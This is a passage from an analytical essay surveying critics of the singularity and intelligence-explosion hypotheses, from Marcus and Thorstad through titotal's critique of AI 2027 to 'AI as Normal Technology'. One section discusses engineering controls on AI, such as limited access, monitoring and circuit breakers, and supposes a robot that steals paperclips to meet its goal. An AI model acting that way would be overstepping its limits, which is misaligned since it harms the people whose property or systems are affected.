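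In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that he had told Newton by email, before the essay appeared, that human-level AI would come but would need new ideas. He was betting on a slowdown, but said that even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to start preparing now, because a global treaty might take ten years. He also rejected the choice between the two camps, arguing that a system that makes things up can be dangerous for that very reason if an army uses it to choose targets. He said that being a sceptic had brought him ridicule and hate mail rather than comfort, and that few sceptics were known for comforting anyone.

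Marcus made the stronger case. An explanation of why people hold a view should begin with the view itself, and Marcus demanded a global treaty, which people who look to AI scepticism for comfort do not usually do. Newton may have been right about some of Marcus's readers, but he gave no evidence about them. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley objected to Newton's account of the movement. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *11th December 2024* that Riley had found at least nine groups of sceptics. A single motive is unlikely to explain them all. Willison thought his own place among the "Technical AI Skeptics", who study what AI can and cannot do and enjoy its odd mistakes, sounded right.

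Newton defended himself in a further article, and Marcus responded by explaining why Newton held his views. In *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus placed Newton among the "fan boys" and suggested that part of the trouble may be that journalists get too close to the industry. He also quoted another critic's charge that Newton repeats what Mark Zuckerberg wants in order to keep his access. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* made a similar accusation about industry talking points. Marcus ended his article by longing for the days when academics regarded misrepresenting an opponent as an intellectual crime.

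The underlying dispute was about a factual question, whether progress in AI was slowing down. Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving robustly. The Olympiad results of July 2025, and the proofs that AI has produced since, went against him. Marcus had also told Newton that if generative AI improved, it would probably be because developers had added something besides more data and computing power. How far he was right about that is still debatable, but Newton's access to Zuckerberg is not evidence either way.

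### When motives should count

An expert who can check a technical argument directly can ignore who employs the person making it. But most people who follow the dispute about AI have to rely on what experts tell them, so the experts' motives matter a great deal to them.

Those motives can matter without explaining everything. Suppose that an expert with no stake in the matter would predict superintelligence with a probability of 0.5 if it were coming and 0.1 if it were not, again a ratio of five. Now suppose that one expert in ten would predict it regardless, because their job or friendships depend on doing so. The probability that a randomly chosen expert predicts it becomes 0.55 if it is coming and 0.19 if it is not. The ratio drops from 5 to about 2.9, and the prediction raises an outsider's credence from 10% to only 24%, instead of 36%. If half the experts would predict it regardless,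 the credence rises to just 13%.

An outsider who examines the proponents' motives should examine the critics' motives too. May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, attributes the hostility of intellectuals and artists to fear for their incomes and status. Suppose a group of critics is five times as likely to dismiss superintelligence if it is not coming as if it is, and an outsider trusts the proponents equally. If she starts by giving superintelligence a 10% chance, the two groups' testimony cancels out and she stays at 10%. If she disregards only the critics because of their motives, she ends at 36%, and if she disregards only the proponents, she ends at about 2%. Disregarding both returns her to 10%. Her estimate therefore depends on whose motives she chooses to examine, even though she has learned nothing about machines.

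Testimony deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to offer it. A researcher who gives up valuable shares in an AI company to warn against its products is harder to dismiss as self-interested than one whose salary depends on the warning. A chief executive's statement that his own product might kill everyone is harder to interpret. Proponents take it as a confession, while many critics think it advertises how powerful the product is. Since it could be either, it should persuade an outsider less than the researcher's warning does.

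Pressure within a group also matters, because agreement from people who are afraid to disagree is not independent evidence. *the ai safety debate needs ai skeptics*, a Tech Policy Press piece by an artist who works with AI's glitches, describes policy meetings where anyone who raises a doubt first apologises for sounding like a sceptic. The apology seems to give the speaker credibility. If such apologies are common, agreement about superintelligence among twenty people in one of those meetings is much weaker evidence than agreement among twenty strangers. This is only one person's observation, but others could check it by asking the participants for their views in private.

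A conflict of interest is a reason to look more closely at the work. Medical journals ask researchers to declare who funded a drug trial, and they also publish the methods and results, so a reader who distrusts the company can check them for mistakes.

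## Critics who argued on technical ground

As proponents had asked, some critics left motives aside and disputed what machines will be able to do. The physicist Richard Jones, one of the earlier of these critics, challenged claims about the nanotechnology that many singularitarians expected to arrive with superintelligence.

### Jones and Anissimov

In 2008 Jones criticized the engineer Eric Drexler in an article for a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on the singularity. Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) had predicted "assemblers" that would put atoms in place and build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Michael Anissimov, who had pressed Carrico on the same technology a year earlier, published a long answer on his blog. Jones replied in *Nanotechnology and the singularitarians* (2008), and the two continued the debate in the comments.

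Drexler's supporters took the molecular machines in living cells as proof that such machines are possible. Jones answered that they prove only that machines of the biological kind are possible. Matter behaves differently at that scale, where surfaces stick together and heat keeps everything in motion. Biological machines exploit these conditions, whereas Drexler's designs apply ordinary mechanical engineering and have to overcome them. Jones added that biologists had learned a great deal about cells' machines since the early 1990s, and that each discovery made them look less like miniature factory equipment.

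Jones had also suggested that Drexler's processes might work only in extreme cold and a near-perfect vacuum. Anissimov replied that this might not matter much if nanomachines could make the refrigeration and vacuum equipment for the price of the raw materials. Jones objected that most of the price of advanced equipment covers the cost of developing it, and that this cost keeps rising in the chip industry. Anissimov answered that chip factories are expensive because they cannot copy themselves. He may have been right about chip factories, but he assumed self-copying machines in an argument about whether anyone can build them.

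Jones and Anissimov also disagreed about whom Jones should answer. Anissimov complained that Jones kept attacking Kurzweil, who was an easier target. Jones had started with the books by Kurzweil and Drexler because most readers got their ideas from them. That made sense for a magazine article but less sense for a reply to Anissimov. When Anissimov wrote that he felt mechanical nanotechnology was probably possible, Jones asked, "why is what you feel an argument?" He advised anyone who wanted to judge the matter to learn some surface chemistry and solid-state physics.

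Anissimov treated Jones as a serious critic and answered him point by point. But he observed that nanotechnology and runaway machine intelligence are entirely distinct, so even if Jones was right about everything, he had ruled out only one of the tools a superintelligence might use.

In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion itself, giving six arguments that a singularity is possible but unlikely. Yampolskiy (2017) responded to each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* and reached similar conclusions, except that he leaned towards a singularity happening.

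### The growth equation

Whether the explosion Good predicted would happen depends on how much each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next one. A simple way to write this is

dI/dt = cI^r

Here, I is the intelligence of the best machines, t is time, c sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly progress depends on the intelligence already reached. This is a teaching model. There is no agreed way to measure I, and no single number could capture everything that affects research.

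If c = 1 and intelligence starts at 1, the solution is I = (1 + (1 − r)t)^(1/(1 − r)), or e^t when r is exactly 1. Three values of r lead to very different futures:

| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.25 | 4 | 36 |
| r = 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | unbounded | no value |

With r = 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about 0.69 units of time. With r = 0.5, machines keep improving forever, but the first doubling takes 0.83 units, the second 1.17, and later ones longer still. With r = 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units, the second 0.41, and later ones shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into two units. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

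No real machine becomes infinitely intelligent, so an equation with r above 1 must stop applying at some point. The dispute is about whether r is above 1 once machines do the research, and whether it stays there long enough for the machines to far surpass people.

### Thorstad's five reasons

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, which Carrico had refused to grant, and that machines may approach the human level. His main doubt is whether intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

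He points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years, which is too slow for an explosion. In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied divided by the difficulty of making further improvements, which he calls recalcitrance. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and difficulty stays constant, r is 1. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that difficulty is inversely proportional to intelligence, which makes r equal to 2. Intelligence then grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

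Thorstad's first reason for doubt is that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable at the outset, require extraordinary evidence. He thinks sustained growth of this kind is improbable because rapid growth so often levels off. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population fitted the past well and predicted an infinite population by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion. This reason alone supports a low starting credence but doesn't establish how much evidence would raise it.

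Thorstad's second argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased the research behind each doubling about eighteenfold. Using machines as researchers would not help for long, he argues, because they would also run out of easy ideas.

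Ideas do get harder to find, but an intelligence explosion requires only that the supply of research grow faster than the difficulty. Thorstad's own example can be read as supporting the proponents. Between 1971 and 2014, research effort on chips doubled about four times, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty-one times. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have become much faster. That did not happen, because the chips were not doing the research themselves. Nobody knows whether twice the computing power would produce twice the research.

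Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Better AI might write code in seconds and still have to wait for a power station to be built. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis* accepted that bottlenecks matter for forecasting but denied that they count against a fast takeoff. They do count against a takeoff that requires research to go thousands of times faster, but they are weaker evidence against a tenfold speed-up, which would still be enough to worry a government.

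The fourth reason is physical limits. Transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat, and a new chip factory costs billions. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet obstacles like these. He is surely right about hardware, but its limits matter less if AI can improve a great deal on existing chips, which is why his opponents have since turned to software.

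Thorstad's fifth reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains.

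Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiply the stronger player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invited anyone who disliked his measures to supply one that grows exponentially, and said that nobody had yet provided a plausible one. In 2025 the research group METR supplied a candidate, the "time horizon", which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Critics can still argue that task length is no better a measure of intelligence than a chess rating.

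Thorstad's case is stronger when he examines the evidence proponents had offered. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was somewhat more able than most people, designed a computer while most people designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that one case from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, cannot show that returns will hold up over many rounds of improvement. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. Bostrom had supported his claim that difficulty falls by supposing that capacity doubled every eighteen months with roughly constant effort. In the working paper, Thorstad (2022) answered that effort on chips had grown eighteenfold.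 That removes Bostrom's evidence for r = 2 but does not show that r is below 1.

### How journals received the criticism

The paper published in 2024 is milder than the 2022 working paper. The working paper describes the hypothesis's growth assumptions as "implausible" and the case for it as "surprisingly thin". The published version describes the assumptions as "undersupported" and recommends a "low" credence in the hypothesis, up from "very low".

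Thorstad does not state his own credence. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explains that his arguments do not support any particular number and that referees would make him remove one. He prefers to show that an argument is inconclusive and let readers decide how improbable its conclusion is. A proponent who wants a probability will find this frustrating, but Thorstad does say which assumption he rejects and why, which is more useful.

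Thorstad says the most common reason leading journals reject his papers on effective altruism is that referees or editors think the views he criticises are too poor to deserve comment. One editor rejected his paper on power-seeking AI partly out of worry that a critical takedown "could lend legitimacy" to its targets. Carrico had refused a technical debate for nearly the same reason. Critics who make the technical objections that proponents demand may therefore have trouble publishing them, and proponents who search the journals will find fewer such objections than academics have in mind.

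Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety, in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that people kept asking him to respond to forum posts and chats, which he did not think met the standard for an academic reply. He chose to address the singularity hypothesis because Chalmers and Bostrom had defended it in serious publications, although he thought it was already losing popularity.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

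In 2025, Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and a co-author replied to Thorstad and other recent critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments behind it, and is much less vulnerable to the critics' objections.

Thorstad was unimpressed by "weak" versions of the singularity hypothesis. He told Into AI Safety that their defenders now say only that AI will keep improving until it reaches artificial general intelligence, and drop the claims that growth will accelerate and that machines will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the leading human. He called this "an entirely different claim" that needs a different discussion, and accused its defenders of backing away from what proponents had said. He noted that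 a 2012 anthology had included accelerating growth in the definition of the singularity.

Thorstad has the history right. Good wrote that human intelligence would be left far behind, and a claim that drops this is a retreat. But people who give up the part of a claim that a critic has damaged are doing what the critic wanted, and the weaker version still has to be judged on its own merits. If automated research ran ten times as fast as human research and never accelerated after that, ten years of progress would arrive in one year, and another ten in the next. Nothing would become infinite, and the speedup would stay within the tenfold limit in Thorstad's example of a bottleneck, yet lawmakers would have about a tenth of the time they expected.

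The abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but treats it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities in ways that matter for safety. Thorstad's criticism appears to have moved the discussion to this extent.

### Whether software can improve fast enough

*Rebooting the singularity* also defends the strong version, with evidence about the growth of software and a new mathematical model. Davidson's central question is how many times the software doubles in quality when the total thinking that has gone into AI research doubles. If the answer is more than once, and if software that is twice as good does twice as much research, each round of improvement takes less time than the last.

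Here s denotes the answer, to distinguish it from the r in the growth equation. Software improves according to dI/dt = sI^(2 − 1/s). An s of 1 gives an exponent of 1, and an s of 2 gives 1.5. An s of 0.5 gives an exponent of 0, which means progress at a constant rate. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when s does.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of how fast software improves, measured by how quickly the computing needed for a given result falls. The requirement halved about every 15 months for image recognition and about every 8 months for training language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months for the latter. The report lowers the language model figure to about 6 months to account for other improvements. It concludes that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has been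 growing, which implies an s above 1. But among algorithms in general, nearly half of the families that researchers examined had gained almost no efficiency over several decades.

The estimates of s are uncertain enough to leave the answer open. A commenter noticed a misplaced decimal point in one estimate in *Rebooting the singularity*. Its 90% range should have been 0.82 to 2.42, but the lower end was given as 0.082. The author who replied agreed and found that another figure had come from the wrong column of the source. The corrected range still includes values on both sides of 1.

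The same commenter, probably the blogger titotal, questioned the assumption that twice the computing power gives twice as many researchers, arguing that five copies of a chatbot don't produce ideas five times as good because the copies are identical. The author replied by imagining Ava, a very talented researcher whom a machine can duplicate. Copies of Ava could work on different problems and learn different things, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less able ones. The commenter granted that a couple of copies might work as hoped, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "literal groupthink factory". The author conceded that the assumption was not true by definition but still thought it approximately right. One test would be to give the same research budget to many copies of one model and to a mixture of different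 models.

The biggest disagreement is about computing power. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, so doubling the researchers without adding chips may achieve little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a rough estimate from figures for AI labs, and the result depends heavily on how much computing contributes to progress. Software efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 1.1 a year, so it roughly triples annually. Research labour grows at 0.85 and computing at 1.3. If all progress comes from researchers, s is 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, and an explosion is possible.

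If computing is given two-thirds of the weight, the combined input grows at about 1.15 and s falls to about 0.96, just under the threshold. But this assumes that the supply of computing for experiments keeps pace with the software. If the number of chips is fixed and only the number of researchers grows, just a third of the input grows with the software. The effective value of s is then 0.96/3, or about 0.3, and progress slows down.

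Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment and training run needs, so the same chips can run more of them. If that effect were complete, the relevant figure would be 0.96 again, too close to 1 for such rough data to show whether it is above or below. To learn more, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes, among other tests, that labs give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and measure how much less the teams with smaller amounts achieve.

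The assumption that chips stay fixed is itself artificial. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others; for example, better software might help people design chips. In their model, automation makes explosive growth more likely by offsetting diminishing returns and strengthening these links. Thorstad acknowledges that such counter-models exist, but says people more often tell him they never made the claim.

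### How much AI speeds up AI research

Models of this kind describe what happens when machines do all of the research. Measurements of what machines already do are harder to interpret than they look. According to Forethought, by early 2025 the best AI systems could beat human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, but the experts did better when both had more time. In a randomised trial METR ran that year, sixteen experienced programmers took 19% longer over tasks on their own open-source projects when they could use AI tools, yet afterwards they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust researchers' impressions of their own speed.

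In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by the company's own models, and people supervised the work. The share rose very rapidly, but it doesn't measure how much faster research became. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the share reached 90%, the same calculation would make research ten times as fast.

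Thorstad's bottleneck argument and the proponents' trend are consistent with the same arithmetic. Work speeds up slowly while AI does a small share of it, and very steeply as that share approaches 100%, so a modest speed-up today is weak evidence of what full automation would bring. Better evidence would be which tasks humans still do, and whether each new generation of models takes more or less time to arrive when computing power is held fixed.

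### titotal on AI 2027

The forecast *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, put dates on the argument about growth. Scott Alexander wrote its story, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and a team of forecasters supplied appendices and computer code. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The computational physicist titotal had meant to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail. But it kept spreading, so titotal read the code and that June published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

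The critique concerns only the first stage of the forecast, the time until a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job thirty times as fast and thirty times as cheaply as a person. One of the two methods projects METR's time horizon, here the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, forward until it reaches a threshold. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set the threshold at tasks that take a person ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks.

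Each forecaster gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve and about 40% to a "superexponential" one. Both curves start in 2025 from a horizon of 15 minutes that takes 4.5 months to double. On the second curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal worked out the equation, which the forecasters had not written down. With t in months,

H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

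After 45 months the bracketed term reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. The formula is the growth equation again, with r at about 1.15. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was negative and partly imaginary.

A formula can be useful for a while even if it breaks down later, and the forecasters switched to another method once the horizon passed their threshold. titotal's more serious complaint was that the date hardly depends on where AI starts. With Lifland's threshold of ten years, at 2,000 working hours a year, the curve reaches the threshold in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds. A starting horizon sixty billion times shorter therefore delays the date by only eight months, compared with more than thirteen years on the exponential curve. A Reddit user had tried 15 nanoseconds in the full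 simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

The simulation drew many of its parameters at random to allow for uncertainty, but it fixed two of them. One was the starting horizon of 15 minutes, although METR's graph showed error bars. The other was the 10% reduction, which titotal found to be among the most influential numbers in the model and which the forecasters had not explained. The reduction and the initial doubling time determine when the horizon becomes infinite. Halving the reduction to 5% would delay that point from 45 months to 90.

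Past data cannot easily settle which curve is right, because they separate late. After 20 months the exponential curve gives a horizon of about 5 hours and the other about 12. After 40 months they give about 120 hours and 470,000 hours. The case for the steeper curve therefore has to rest on reasons, and titotal went through them:

- The forecasters noted that companies now release models sooner after training than they used to. titotal replied that this makes recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.
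- They suggested that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this, since AI learns from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones.
- They pointed to a doubling time of 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025. METR had warned that this could be a one-time gain from a new kind of training, and a recent speed-up would not single out this curve even if it lasted.

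titotal had sent Lifland the draft to check for factual errors, and called the forecasters open and helpful. Lifland had already released an updated model, which allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure, and he promised further changes.

The forecasters published their full answer in December 2025. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, they admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors". When they fixed every problem that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the time-horizon method's median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's parameters, which they called a substantial change. They still rejected most of the criticisms, and in the LessWrong version, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, they denied that the mistakes made the model "bad".

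A delay of 27 months is large for a forecast that put the event about two years away, but small for the question of whether superhuman coders might arrive this decade. The forecasters had never claimed that 2027 was the median date for the whole scenario, only that it was plausible, and it remains possible under the corrected model. But many readers took the precise graphs as a sign that the date had been calculated from data, and titotal showed that the date came largely from the choice of curve.

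Other people who worry about AI praised titotal's critique. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, called it "real engagement" and thanked titotal for sharing code and giving the forecasters a chance to respond. Zvi also objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title and thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* says its writer had earlier set the probability of the superexponential curve to roughly zero because it looked suspicious, but had not noticed how strange it was. Thorstad, who thought the forecasters were capable of well-grounded research, told Into AI Safety that he was disheartened by a piece whose arguments "really weren't there" on close inspection.

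The two sides still dispute how to act without a good model. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and wanted a model to have strong conceptual support or a record of matching data before anyone relied on it. Lifland thought his team's model was the "least bad" one available, and the December reply argued that a model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. It compared the project to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help people prepare even though nobody expects a real war to go the same way.

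The comparison to a war game suits the story better than it suits the dates. Officers can learn from a war game without believing that the invasion will come in a particular month, but someone who leaves university because they expect superintelligence in two years is relying on the date. For that person, which curve the forecasters prefer matters less than the fact that a reasonable change to the curve moves the date by years. The shape of the curve was still under discussion in August 2026, when AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) listed "When do time horizons go infinite?" among its topics.

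## Critics who say the question is the wrong one

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi think arguments about when a growth curve reaches infinity get in the way of more useful work. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight Institute, May 2026), they complain of "irresolvable fights about the exact timeline of the countdown to infinity" and ask researchers to study what AI is doing to institutions now. Other critics also set aside the probability of superintelligence and put a different question first, either because they think it is more urgent or because they think the old one makes no sense.

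### AI as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi call it "a scandal" that the singularity, a dream of the 1990s, still shapes debate. They point out that the idea is at least twenty years older than large language models, which began as an improvement in machine translation. Many of the people who built and funded these models already believed in the singularity and planned their businesses around it.

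Farrell and Shalizi also think the belief does damage. Soon after Donald Trump won his second term, one of them asked a person close to DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government, whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person said it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. One anonymous conversation can't show how much the belief contributed to the cuts, which they say had many causes. But the person was using a forecast to justify dismissals that would be hard to undo if the forecast failed.

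The age of the idea is not evidence against it. If anything, a forecast that comes true deserves more credit if it was made before the technology existed. The complaint applies better to people who see a chatbot and assume that the old story is about to come true.

Farrell and Shalizi's alternative starts from "coarse-graining", which means simplifying something complicated by keeping only a few important features. Macaques do this when they exchange signals of submission. The troop ends up with a rough shared ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight.

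Large societies need simplified categories that work among strangers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers could trade without inspecting every load. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix just enough good grain into poor grain for the blend to earn a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed, but they had trouble organising against a system that looked purely technical. The grades left out information that people could profit from if they knew how to exploit it.

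Farrell and Shalizi compare AI with markets and bureaucracies because all three condense information. A language model condenses an enormous body of text, a market condenses information into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses it into categories and statistics. Each handles more information than any person could, and each loses details that matter to somebody. People have also long talked about markets and states as if they had minds of their own. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, Farrell quotes a 2010 essay in which Shalizi called markets and bureaucracies vast, inhuman systems with a drive to expand, and warned that even "purpose" was too human a word for that drive.

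The comparison suggests questions that researchers can study. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders ask a language model to summarise provincial reports, the officials who write them will try to influence the summaries. A model might also summarise thousands of public comments on a proposed rule well, yet miss the one that describes a problem nobody had foreseen.

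None of this refutes the singularity hypothesis, and Farrell and Shalizi do not say it does. They decline to test their approach against accounts centred on artificial general intelligence, because a complex description is almost bound to be more accurate than a simplified argument. They also decline to predict the future, and admit that the interactions they study may become irrelevant "when the bots come marching in", though they call that a hope and not a rational forecast. They offer a good research programme, which someone who expects superintelligence in 2035 could join without contradiction.

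### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on probabilities of extinction. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI's effects will take decades to spread and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures, not that it is unimportant.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the development of products and from changes in how people and organisations work. Invention can be fast while the other two are slow. Electricity did little for productivity in the first forty years or so after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners didn't gain much from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers. Similarly,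 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI further. The software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and it did well in Epic's own tests. But one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such failures to keep organisations cautious wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

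Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that capability has to bring power, meaning the ability to change the world. Many proponents want to make sure that a very powerful AI would share human aims, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use known engineering methods to stop AI from gaining that much power. A company can give a program access only to what it needs, monitor what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit. A robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, which is a large omission because an army at war may accept risks that a hospital would not.

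### The reply from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputed six of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argued that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked only at the most cautious ones. Hospitals may still lack a good sepsis tool, but individual doctors type their cases into ChatGPT without asking the hospital. The group cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

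That September, in a guide to their essay on the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two sides disagree even about what doctors are doing now, but the two surveys evidently counted different things, and neither measured how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment.

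The more important disagreement is about the AI companies. A company that builds AI can use its own models for research without a hospital committee's permission. The AI Futures Project expects this research to speed up until it produces superintelligence. The superintelligence could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of delay are obvious.

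Both sides cite self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers had to collect experience on real roads without killing people. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay shows only that present AI needs far more examples than people do. One reader of the reply, who had taught adults to ride motorcycles, suspected that much of the skill is already built into the human body. If so, the few months a teenager needs are a poor guide to the least experience a machine would need.

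Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent because nobody can place different kinds of mind on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project responds with a borrowed joke that it is hard to say whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a fair point because a scale can be useless for close comparisons and still work for extreme ones, but it does not show that a machine far more intelligent than people is possible.

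The AI Futures Project complained that it could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a date for transformative AI. They had said that 2027 would look much like 2025, but they would not describe 2035 or 2045. They think "this kind of scenario forecasting" makes sense only within their opponents' worldview. They say that *AI as Normal Technology* states a worldview and does not try to defend a proposition. But the essay does make predictions, some of which can be tested.

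Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions concern abilities that proponents often expect a superintelligence to have. One is that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In Metaculus's comparison for summer 2026, ten professionals and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie, whereas the professionals had been well ahead in spring 2025. The tie is consistent with the prediction, though a clear win for the AI systems would contradict it.

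Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not outdo trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already called charitable donations a weak test, since people often give willingly. That reply is fair because they made it in advance, but they would help their critics by naming a test they would accept.

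### The statement of common ground

In July 2025 people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement with Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November and lists eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, and faster and more cheaply.

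| Both sides agree | The *AI 2027* forecasters add | Narayanan and Kapoor add |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives | Strong AGI will more likely than not arrive within a decade | Nobody will build it in a laboratory, because it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal | Progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research | Its arrival that soon would mean their framework had failed |
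| AI may match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some benchmarks show how close AI is to automating its own research | People will still do many jobs better than AI for at least 50 years |
| In 2029 AI may still fail at errands such as booking a flight, and strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Developers will probably fix such failures within ten years | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
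| AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Something more important than any earlier technology will soon follow | Its effects will spread as gradually as those of earlier technologies |
| Nobody has solved the problem of making AI behave as people intend, so other safeguards are necessary | Those safeguards will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman | Those safeguards will help people manage AI's effects |
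| AI should not control critical systems | People might hand over some control later, after rigorous checks | |
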